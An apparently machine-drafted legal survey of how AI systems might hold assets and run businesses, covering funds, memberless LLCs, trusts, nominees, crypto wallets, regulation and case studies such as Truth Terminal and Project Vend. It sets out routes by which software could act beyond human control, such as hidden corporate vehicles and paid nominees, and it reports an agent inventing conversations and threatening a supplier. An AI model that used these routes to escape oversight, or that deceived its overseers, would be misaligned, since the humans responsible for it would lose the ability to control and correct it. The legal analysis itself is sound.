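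In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig explored how the law might deal with crimes by humanlike machines. He considered applying the rules for defective products, dangerous animals, slaves, children and adults of diminished capacity, and thought that machines might gain legal standing gradually, as slaves had. Few scholars took notice, and Harris counts seven citations before 2007.

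*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992), an essay by a law professor, attracted far more attention. It asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. Solum hoped this concrete legal question would force people arguing about whether computers could really think to say what practical difference it made. Unlike a Roman slave with a peculium, his trustee would have had title to the property it managed.

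Somebody would still have to pay if the program mismanaged the trust. According to the blog Law of Robots (2011), Solum suggested that the program could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. Two years after Solum's essay, the practising lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed "electronic personalities", partly to shield people from liability. He also developed a model based on insurance, and the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor developed one based on a deposit.

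### A register of programs and their funds

Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer and former programmer, combined the deposit and the insurance in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. He had in mind programs that buy and sell for their owners. If such programs trade only on one exchange, its members can agree in advance who pays when something goes wrong, but Katz wanted programs to be able to deal with anyone. He doubted that the obvious rule for such dealings, that the owner pays for everything, would always be fair. He imagined a programming error that makes a program overpay wildly, and asked whether a seller who should have noticed could still demand the inflated price from the owner.

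Under Katz's scheme, an owner could choose whether to register a program. The owner of an unregistered program would be strictly liable for whatever it did. Anyone could look up who owned a registered program, how large its fund was, and how much of the fund was already committed to earlier deals. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. Katz expected the guarantor to ask for the full amount as a deposit at first, then accept a smaller deposit and an annual fee once it knew how risky the program was. In return for registering, the owner would risk only the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

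Suppose a program that buys office supplies has a fund of €100,000. It has agreed that supplier A can claim up to €45,000 if its deal fails, and supplier B up to €30,000, which leaves €25,000. When the program asks supplier C for €40,000 worth of paper on credit, C can see that the fund would not cover the full price and can ask for part of it in cash. If A's deal then fails and costs A €60,000, A recovers €45,000 from the fund and loses the other €15,000.

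These suppliers are better informed than a Roman slave's creditors were, and they don't need to race each other to win a court judgment, because the scheme reserves a share of the fund for each deal. Katz asked in a footnote what stopped a Roman master from taking the fund back. The praetor's rule against withdrawals in bad faith only partly prevented this. A bank's guarantee should protect creditors better, even if the owner goes bankrupt.

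Reserving money for every deal is expensive, though. A program that places 200 orders a day, each with a possible claim of €50, needs a fund of €300,000 if every claim stays open for thirty days. If suppliers confirm within two days that they are satisfied, it needs only €20,000. Katz considered this the hardest part of the scheme. He suggested either a time limit on claims or a system like eBay's ratings, in which both sides report that a deal went well.

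### Electronic persons

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, proposed a "digital peculium" in his book *The Laws of Robots* (2013). He worried that trading programs could ruin the people who used them. Strict liability would protect other people mainly by discouraging anyone from using such programs, whereas a fund or insurance would let the owner know the most he could lose.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage by robots. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons. The proposals included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund with limited liability for those who paid into it, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The last proposal, which attracted most of the attention, was that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good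 any damage they may cause". The Financial Times' *Roman law offers a better guide to robot rights than sci-fi* (2017) appeared the same month.

In April 2018, experts in robotics, AI and law published an open letter against electronic personality. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because the status of a human would give a robot human rights and the company model relies on people to run the company. In 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission concluded that existing law would be adequate with some changes, without making machines legal persons. Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020.

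Chesterman (2026) groups the 2017 resolution with publicity stunts such as Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in *From Slaves to Synths*. That seems harsh, given how practical the rest of Parliament's list was. The objections were to personhood, which a fund does not require. Izumo (2018) makes this distinction in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, treating electronic personhood as premature and turning to Pagallo's fund as another way to fit robots into the law.

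### More than one remedy

Heine and Quintavalla think scholars have paid too much attention to the peculium, which was only one part of the Roman system. A creditor's choice among the six remedies depended largely on what the master had authorised. Heine and Quintavalla would likewise match an owner's liability for software to the software's authority.

A firm that put a program in charge of ordering stock would owe the full price of the stock, as a Roman did when he appointed a slave to manage his shop. If the program did something outside that job, the firm would not be liable, though its manufacturer or programmer might be. If the firm let the program look for its own business opportunities, it would owe no more than the amount of a fund fixed in advance. Sometimes a human and a program work so closely together that nobody can tell which made a mistake. The owner would have to pay if he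 had benefited from the work, and could try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

This improves on a single fund. If every program came with limited liability, a firm could place its ordinary orders through software and avoid paying for goods it had always meant to buy. But the firm would have to publish the limits of the program's job, as Roman masters did on notices outside their shops, so that suppliers could tell which orders it was bound to pay for.

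The proposal for dealing with cartels is less convincing. If pricing programs learned to collude, a court would create a pool of money to compensate the victims, on the model of the *actio tributoria*. That action did not make masters give up the profits of overcharging, so a court that used it this way would be making a new rule.

### Letting the program hold something

In Katz's scheme, the program has no legal capacities, and its income belongs to its owner. Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor would go further. They argue that legislators, not judges, should create a special status for AI systems that meet technical standards. At first, this status would fall short of personhood. Contracts made through the system would be valid, and owners and users who followed the rules could lose only what they had committed to it. In their view, such a system would already be on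 its way to becoming a legal person.

Diana Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, proposes giving sufficiently capable systems a limited "capacity to act in the law". Such a system could make binding transactions over the assets assigned to it, and those assets would be used to pay any claims. The standard of care it had to meet would depend on its technical certification. Mocanu also suggests that insurance may need to be compulsory and that the system's income would be taxable.

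A supplier might hardly notice whether the system or its owner owned the assets, since he would claim against a limited fund either way. It would matter to the owner, because if the system owned them, his own creditors presumably could not seize them and he might not be free to take them back, which is security no Roman slave had.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes ruling out even a modest form of AI personhood. The American law professor Nadia Batenka objects that if a system gains more legal status as it becomes more capable, and that status protects its developer from liability, the developer has a reason to release powerful systems before testing them properly. Technical standards and compulsory insurance would reduce this danger if regulators and insurers could tell which systems were safe.

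### Borrowing from slave law

In a 2023 book chapter, the philosopher David Gunkel condemns proposals to treat robots as slaves, which he calls "Slavery 2.0" (abstract on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). Chesterman finds the history of the peculium interesting but thinks that long-discarded slave laws are not the strongest basis for an argument. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) anticipates such criticism. Deibel condemns slavery and does not want to revive Roman institutions, but she thinks the Roman jurists' reasoning is still useful because they had to deal with people whom the law treated as both persons and things.

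The origin of a rule doesn't show whether it is good or bad, and the Romans also applied this one to free sons. Katz's scheme could be described as an insured deposit without mentioning Rome. The Roman evidence is useful mainly for showing how such a fund worked in practice, and in one respect it is discouraging. Roman masters relied on the fear of punishment and the hope of freedom to keep slaves honest. As Katz observed, programs can be neither punished nor freed, so a digital fund would have to work without those incentives.

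Chesterman also denies that software needs a new legal status to trade. Under American state laws based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract made by a program can bind the person using it. He compares a faulty algorithm to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer rather than the pen.

The comparison works less well for programs that choose their own methods. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other programs, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for this, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards, and trace the harm back to the people who made the relevant choices. This solution doesn't require a fund or personhood either.

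Another objection is that an electronic person with no property cannot pay anyone. A manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, and the pedestrian would win a worthless judgment. This is a good argument against personhood without money, but not against a fund. Chesterman himself wants owners to provide financial security for the harm their systems might do. He and Katz therefore disagree more about whether the owner's liability should end when that money runs out than about whether to set it aside.

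### Who keeps the gains

A cap on liability lets an owner profit from a program that does more harm than good. Suppose a trading program has a fund of €100,000. Each year it has a nine in ten chance of making €50,000 and a one in ten chance of causing €1 million of damage. On average it causes €55,000 a year more damage than it earns. But the owner can lose only the fund, so on average he gains €35,000 a year by running it. If he had to insure against the whole €1 million, a fair premium would be at least €100,000 a year, and he would switch the program off.

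Suppliers could protect themselves by checking the register, as C did. The €900,000 that the fund doesn't cover would therefore fall mostly on people who never chose to deal with the program, such as other investors caught in a crash. Katz wrote mainly about contracts, and his exceptions for fraud and physical injury would not help these investors. A capped fund works much better for buyers and sellers than for strangers, and protecting strangers seems to require compulsory insurance at a realistic level. Heine and Quintavalla also allow for liability insurance to cover harm outside contracts.

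They would also use the Roman rule that made a master pay for whatever had benefited him, but it would not solve this problem by itself. If the program had nine good years, its owner could take out €450,000 in profits. When the crash came in the tenth, the rule would not make the owner give up that money, because it covered only what the slave had spent for his master's benefit. A legislature could require owners to leave some of the profits in the fund, but that would make the program less attractive to run.

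### Who pays and who decides

Recent proposals combine the fund with other ways of holding AI agents to account. Leibo and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in 2025, compare the digital peculium to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until the conditions for payment are met. They suggest that regulators could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. The Digital Bytes newsletter article *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, whose publisher has a commercial interest in the subject, recommends giving an agent a budget instead of personhood, along with a signed statement of its authority, which would serve the same purpose as the Roman notice.

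Payment from the fund may satisfy a creditor, but it does not stop the program from doing the same thing again. A program whose fund is empty might also copy itself and register under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the owners of a failed company starting a new one to escape the old one's debts. They discuss linking each agent's identity to a human operator, where there is one, and requiring a substantial deposit that the agent would forfeit for misconduct. They also suggest that the companies providing the large models these agents run on could refuse to serve an agent that has lost its registration.

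This last measure would give someone real power over the agent, because the agent could not work without a model. But the measure would not stop an agent that ran on a model anyone can download.

A fund might weaken owners' control over their software. Heine and Quintavalla list the master's reduced need to watch his slave as an advantage of the peculium. An owner who knows the most he can lose has less reason to check what his software is doing and more reason to let it do more. That was partly Katz's purpose, since he wanted to encourage people to use trading programs. If he was right about the effect, a successful digital peculium would increase the amount of property that software controls, even if humans and companies still owned all of it.

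The arrangement also assumes the program has an owner. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Its creditors could claim against the fund until it was empty, but there might be nobody left to refill it or turn the agent off.

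## Companies, trusts and human nominees as vehicles for AI

If an AI agent goes on earning after its owner dies, the money belongs to the owner's estate, even if the heirs have never heard of it. The agent does not inherit the business because, under the general rule LoPucki (2018) gives in *Algorithmic Entities*, algorithms are property, not legal entities.

Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American summary of agency law, which defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another who both agree to it. Dina, who could order flour on Anna's account, met that definition. If a program orders the flour instead, the law treats it only as a tool, but Anna still owes the price.

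UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, has put this result into a text that countries can enact, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The General Assembly took it up in a resolution of December 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not, it is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and that person cannot avoid this merely because the outcome was unexpected.

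An optional article in the text UNCITRAL drafted covers the case that worried Andrew Katz, in which a faulty program offers to pay a wildly inflated price. Under this article, the seller could not rely on the offer if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, reached a similar result without any special statute. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

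These rules attribute a program's actions to the person who uses it. But that person can be a company, and a company need not have a human deciding what it does.

### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to give a program its own company. His method used the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners (members) can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

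Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps for putting an LLC under a program's control. A founder forms the LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the program's output determines the LLC's actions. She transfers the program and its computers to the LLC, then withdraws, leaving it with no members.

The LLC, which no one owns, now owns the money, the computers and the program. Bayern's program is therefore one of the assets of the business it runs, whereas a Roman slave could not be part of his own peculium. The program need not be very sophisticated. Bayern suggests that it could broker online storage, and the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, whom the business would need if somebody sued.

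The last step is the doubtful one, because LLC statutes usually provide for a company to dissolve when it has no members. Minnesota's statute sets the limit at "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states have followed, also has a 90-day rule. But Bayern points out that this rule is not among the dissolution rules that the Act bars an operating agreement from changing. If he is right, the founder could write a much longer period into the agreement, such as ninety years.

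Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that such a company would stop being an LLC. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Its statute also gives management to members or managers, and refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer also thinks courts would reject the scheme as absurd, because legislatures never meant to let software run companies alone.

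Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. The phrase "him or her" cannot require a manager to be human, since companies have managed other companies for decades. Virginia even lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding a member.

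Bayern is more persuasive than his critics on definitions, but his examples give less support to the idea that a company can stay without members permanently. The drafters of the Uniform Act were thinking of "shelf" companies, which somebody forms in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one. A judge could accept a company that does not yet have its first member and still refuse one set up to continue without members forever.

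Bayern also asks how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot's LLC owns it and sue. Bayern doubts that they have any legal claim. He also cannot see what a court would achieve by dissolving the LLC, since the seller should not get the house back and keep the money too.

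The example is a little too convenient because nobody in it has lost anything. An unpaid builder would have a claim, and so might the founder's heirs or her creditors, who could argue that she never effectively gave the assets away. Even then, the company could still own property and go to court after dissolution while someone wound up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern also describes a variant that avoids leaving a company without a member. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, consistent with the statutes. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies questionable but accepts that this variant would work.

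With no owner to overrule the program, only outsiders could stop it. A state can regulate, sue or dissolve this LLC as it could any other, and whoever runs the servers can switch them off. But they might not know that a program controls the company. Under the Uniform Act, the public certificate contains little more than the company's name, its address and a registered agent who receives legal papers. The operating agreement, which would reveal the program's role, stays private.

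### Why one permissive state may be enough

American courts judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state that chartered it, wherever the company does business. Bayern (2019) therefore argued on an Oxford law blog that autonomous companies could operate widely if just one jurisdiction allowed them.

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts much of this analysis and finds it alarming. States and small countries earn money by selling company charters. In 2005 more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from companies. A legislature that banned algorithms from controlling companies would lose customers, because founders who wanted such a company would buy a charter for one elsewhere.

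LoPucki tested how closely Delaware checks who runs a company. State law requires a board of human directors unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report for 2016 that named no directors, and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. This is strong evidence that the registry would not notice a company run by software. It is weaker evidence that a court would uphold one, since a human, LoPucki, was behind BA 230 and nobody challenged it.

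A program could also spread its risk by copying itself and forming a company for each copy. LoPucki imagines a program with one company in each of ten jurisdictions that are all 90 per cent likely to ban such companies. On average, one company would survive. If the jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that at least one company survives is about 65 per cent. Legislatures tend to copy each other, though, so the true chance would probably be lower.

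Bayern sees little new danger in this, because a program can already do the same things through one willing human. LoPucki answers that a human can go to prison, feel shame, and will usually refuse to go past some point, whereas a program that controls a company has none of these limits unless somebody built them in. He expects such companies to be most successful in crime. He is right that the human collaborator is a safeguard, but a company without human controllers would still need people to sign leases and appear in court, and they can also refuse if they understand what they are working for.

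### Directors who follow the program's advice

A simple way for a business owner to have software run her company is to stay on as shareholder, appoint human directors, and have them do what the software recommends. The company owns the assets. The directors can ignore the software's advice at any time, and the shareholders can replace directors who keep following it.

Company law barely addresses this arrangement. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on their employees and on outside experts, but it is less clear that software counts as either. Under British law, a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow is a shadow director and owes duties to the company. An AI system in that position is not a shadow director, because it is not a person, and it owes the company no duties. The human directors keep all their own duties, including the duty to use independent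 judgment.

A company whose directors approve everything an AI program proposes looks like any other company from outside. Where a state requires its filings to name owners or directors, the names are accurate. The evidence of this arrangement is in the company's emails and software logs, which outsiders see only if a court or regulator demands them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes making this arrangement a recognised form, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The company would own what the systems need to work, including computing power. Arbel and his co-authors expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that each company would come to act coherently and respond to the threat of paying damages. Chesterman, who opposes personhood for AI, accepts that AI systems might have company structures, provided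 that any limit on liability is transparent.

An A-corp's owners could dismiss the software, as Anna could dismiss Boris. But directors who have approved a program's proposals for five years may be no more able than Anna to run the business alone, and the longer this goes on, the more they stand to lose by using their power to say no.

### Trusts and foundations

A trust needs a trustee who can hold title, which an AI system cannot do, so when Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 about an AI trustee, he was asking about changing the law. But a human or a bank can be trustee and let software make the decisions. Many American states allow a trust deed to name an adviser whose instructions the trustee must generally follow. The adviser has to be a legal person, but it could be an LLC whose operating agreement adopts a program's decisions.

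Software could not be the beneficiary of a private trust, because such a trust ordinarily needs someone who can ask a court to enforce it, which a program cannot do. Some offshore jurisdictions, such as the Cayman Islands, allow trusts for a purpose instead, which might include keeping a program running. These trusts require a human or a company to act as enforcer.

Several people can stop a trust. A beneficiary or enforcer can sue, a judge can remove the trustee, and a trustee can resign. A court can appoint a new trustee, so resignation is less of a threat than it was to the Franciscans, who lost their arrangement when the pope refused to go on holding title. A trust may leave fewer public traces than a company, since trust deeds are usually private and many places have no public list of trusts. The bank and the tax office would still have records in the trustee's name.

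A foundation is closer to Bayern's company because, like a waqf, it can hold property that no individual owns. LoPucki notes that a nonprofit corporation in California may have no members, in which case its directors choose their own successors. A Cayman foundation company can also continue without members as long as somebody supervises its directors. Ownerless companies are therefore not new or especially suspect. These laws put people in office to make the decisions, and in many countries a public official also oversees charities and can take them to court.

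Some founders might want to avoid relying on people in office. LoPucki mentions donors whose money went to purposes they had not approved, and suggests that such donors might trust an algorithm more than a board. A donor could get much of what he wanted by writing into the foundation's rules that its directors must follow a program's grant decisions, but the directors might still disobey if they found a good reason to.

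### A human who lends his name

An AI system could use a nominee, as Russian serfs did when they bought land in their lord's name. It would pay or persuade someone to open an account, sign a lease or register a company, and then tell him what to do. If the instructions came by email, he might believe that his employer was human.

The nominee has title, so he can end the arrangement by keeping the money. If he held it for another human, that person could sue him. Nobody can sue on behalf of the software, although its owner, if it has one, might claim the money after finding out. In this respect the software would be no better off than the Franciscans were with a dishonest intermediary.

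An AI system could keep the stakes low, as the miller did with Boris. A nominee who earns €1,000 a month and holds €6,000 loses money by stealing it if he expects the work to last more than six months. If he holds €600,000, he loses money only if he expects the work to last more than fifty years. An AI system that relied on unprotected nominees could therefore control a large sum only by dividing it among many of them.

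A human nominee signs everything in his own name, so this route leaves the clearest trace of all, but the trace leads only to him, not to the AI he acts for. Inventing a person would be riskier. LoPucki thinks an invented human can never be quite safe from discovery, because business partners eventually expect to meet the same person twice, whereas they are used to dealing with a company through a succession of employees.

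A company can also make a nominee less dangerous. Bayern points out that a founder who stays on as the only member can by default rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. He therefore imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to each other, who each receive a small payment for joining. The agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, so eleven refusals would block one, and 20 members have promised in advance to vote no. None of the members has access to the company's money. A court could still dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asked, but judges rarely do so, and Bayern suggests having members sign contracts not to ask.

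### Holding the key

A cryptocurrency wallet does not need to be in a person's name. Any person or program that has its private key, a long secret number, can send the coins in it. If only a program can read the key, that program alone controls the coins.

Coins that a program earns presumably belong in law to the program's owner, and coins that it steals to the victim. But legal title may not help either of them recover the coins after a transfer. Under changes to American commercial law that many states have adopted since 2022, a buyer who pays for a digital asset in good faith, gains control of it and does not know of a competing claim generally takes it free of that claim.

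The operator of the computer running the program is best placed to stop it, and may be able to copy the key as well as cut the power. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars, can freeze them, and the main issuers have often done so for the police. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. Most cryptocurrencies also have a public record of every transfer, showing which wallet paid which, but not who has the keys.

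A wallet alone lets a program do very little. LoPucki's example is a program that locks people's files and demands a ransom. It could receive the bitcoins without any company, but it could not use them to rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it. If no living person or company is using the program, suppliers would also have no one to hold to the contract under the Model Law's rule, so they would be wise to ask for payment in advance.

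### Laws against AI persons, owners and managers

American state legislatures have responded mainly by declaring that AI systems are not persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four states with such laws: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee. Tennessee's governor signed its bill in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported that bills were pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, and that Oklahoma's House had passed one by 94 to 2. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

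States kept introducing bills to deny AI personhood even though an executive order of December 2025 called for them to stop regulating AI on their own (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

A law that only denies AI personhood closes none of the five routes, because none of them requires the software to be a person. In Bayern's scheme, for example, the legal person is the LLC. Oklahoma's bill says that it would not affect the status of any company the law recognised before 1 November 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Denying personhood does rule out the special legal status that scholars such as Novelli, Mocanu and their colleagues want for certified systems.

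Some pending bills, including Ohio's House Bill 469 and the Missouri Senate's *SB 1474*, would also stop AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. SB 1474 would void any such appointment and extend the ban to any "similar role" in a company, partnership or other legal entity. A similar Missouri bill had a committee hearing in March (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*).

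These bans target the memberless company and might block it in the states that pass them. Bayern could answer that his operating agreement only commits the company to act on the program's output, as a contract might commit it to follow a price index, and doesn't appoint the program to any position. The words "similar role" give a Missouri judge a good reason to reject that answer. But Missouri's ban might not apply if the founder chartered the company in Virginia, because courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its management.

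The bans would not cover human directors, trustees or nominees who do whatever the software advises. To cover them, a legislature would have to regulate how people make decisions, and enforcers would have to prove in each case that the person had not exercised their own judgment.

Missouri's bill also says that the law shall not recognise AI systems as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Courts would probably deny AI systems title anyway. The bill cannot remove practical control by denying it in law, just as telling a serf that he did not control his mill would not have stopped him from running it. A program that has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can still send the coins, though the rule might help a human claimant to get them back.

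### Finding the human behind the company

LoPucki thought that four changes were necessary: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithms controlling companies, disclosure of every company's beneficial owners, and international tracing of money in real time. A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its records name someone else. LoPucki doubted that disclosure would come, citing a forecast that gave one such bill in Congress a 1 per cent chance of passing.

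Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From January 2024, it required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, with a copy of an identity document for each. In March 2025, after a series of court challenges, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report, and they need not name American owners. LoPucki was largely right about how strong the resistance would be, although he was wrong about Congress.

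While the original rule applied, a memberless company would have had no human to name, so it would have had to break the law by staying silent or lying. A memberless LLC formed in Virginia today does not have to report anything. Britain, by contrast, requires its companies to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 its registry has been phasing in identity checks on directors and on the people who control companies. This closes the memberless route for companies registered in Britain, but not for foreign ones.

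Registers are much less effective against the other routes. A company whose directors follow a program's advice can report its owners truthfully without mentioning the program. A nominee who takes instructions from software that has no owner may even be telling the truth when he names himself, because the form requires the name of the human behind the company and there may be no other human to name.

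Banks also check identity, but weak checks were one of LoPucki's main concerns. He describes a study in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman and colleagues asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies. Almost half did not demand proper identification, and 22 per cent demanded no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman used a scan of a driving licence with an old address to open an account at one of the five largest American banks. The account was for a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him.

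American rules have become stricter since then. Since May 2018, a bank opening an account for most companies has had to identify and verify each human who owns 25 per cent or more, and one human with significant responsibility for running the company. The exemption of March 2025 did not remove this duty. A memberless company has no owners to list, but to get a bank account it still needs a human manager who is willing to be named. Trustees and foundation directors face similar questions. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a bank account, but its holder usually has to pass an identity check at an exchange to convert the coins into bank deposits.

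A paid nominee passes these checks because his passport is real, but the way he uses the account may give him away. Banks look for customers who receive money and quickly forward it on someone else's instructions, since criminals recruit people to do this. If an AI system divided its money among fifty nominees so that none of them could steal much, it would create fifty accounts of the kind banks look for.

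## AI systems that handle money and run businesses

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system to grow rich from cryptocurrency, did not control its own wallet. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot in 2024 and let it post jokes and manifestos on the social network X. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes the money as a one-time grant to the AI. Helm, writing for The Information, says Andreessen was apparently trying to help fund Ayrey's project. Either way, the software could not own the bitcoin, much as a gift to a Roman slave belonged to his master.

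In October, someone launched a token called GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it after a user on X encouraged it to. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrects the claim that the bot created the token, and notes that Ayrey admitted the bot often relied on human discretion. According to IQ.wiki, an online encyclopaedia of cryptocurrency, the market value of all GOAT tokens rose above $400 million, while the bot's holdings reached about $832,000. The bot's wallet therefore held only about 0.2 per cent of the token its posts had helped popularise.

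People then sent the bot other tokens, hoping it would promote them too. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* puts the wallet's value at around $40 million at one point, with GOAT making up only about $1.5 million. The figure is doubtful because Index.vn dates it to April 2024, before Andreessen's gift. The tokens also could not have been sold for that much at once, since selling so many obscure tokens would have pushed their prices down.

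Ayrey said publicly that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. He discussed spending with Truth Terminal, which asked for $1 million to make a film and for money to "buy" Andreessen. Ayrey said he would consider requests within reason, and compared the arrangement to a child star's trust fund. But the bot had less protection than a child star, because it could not have a trustee taken to court.

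IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that the law treated the holdings as Ayrey's personal property, which caused him legal and tax problems, and that he set up a foundation to manage the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (BBC, October 2025) describes him as still building a non-profit foundation. He wanted it to safeguard the bot's autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights. A foundation could keep the money away from Ayrey's creditors and heirs, but the foundation would own it, and its directors would have to decide how far to follow the bot's wishes.

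Truth Terminal got its money from gifts and speculation, so it is poor evidence of whether an AI system can run a business.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

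Claudius could sell goods, but it had little power to commit anyone to a purchase. Its emails did not reach the outside world. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves at its request and acted as the wholesaler without revealing this to Claudius.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. It gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

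On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered this behavior.

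Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and instructions would fix most of the failures. Its second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) largely supports this. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin almost disappeared. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before ordering. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

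The business did better while Claudius worked under tighter rules. Anthropic still gave Claudius no means of payment, so a person had to approve each purchase.

A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive of Claudius's business, and its approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Roman owners used slaves to watch each other, but Seymour was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same model and shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

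Employees still misled both agents. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his colleague Mihir had won a vote on what to name the chief executive, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The project's human overseers had to reinstate Seymour. On another occasion, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

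The results were worse when Wall Street Journal reporters ran a version of the shop outside Anthropic, with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

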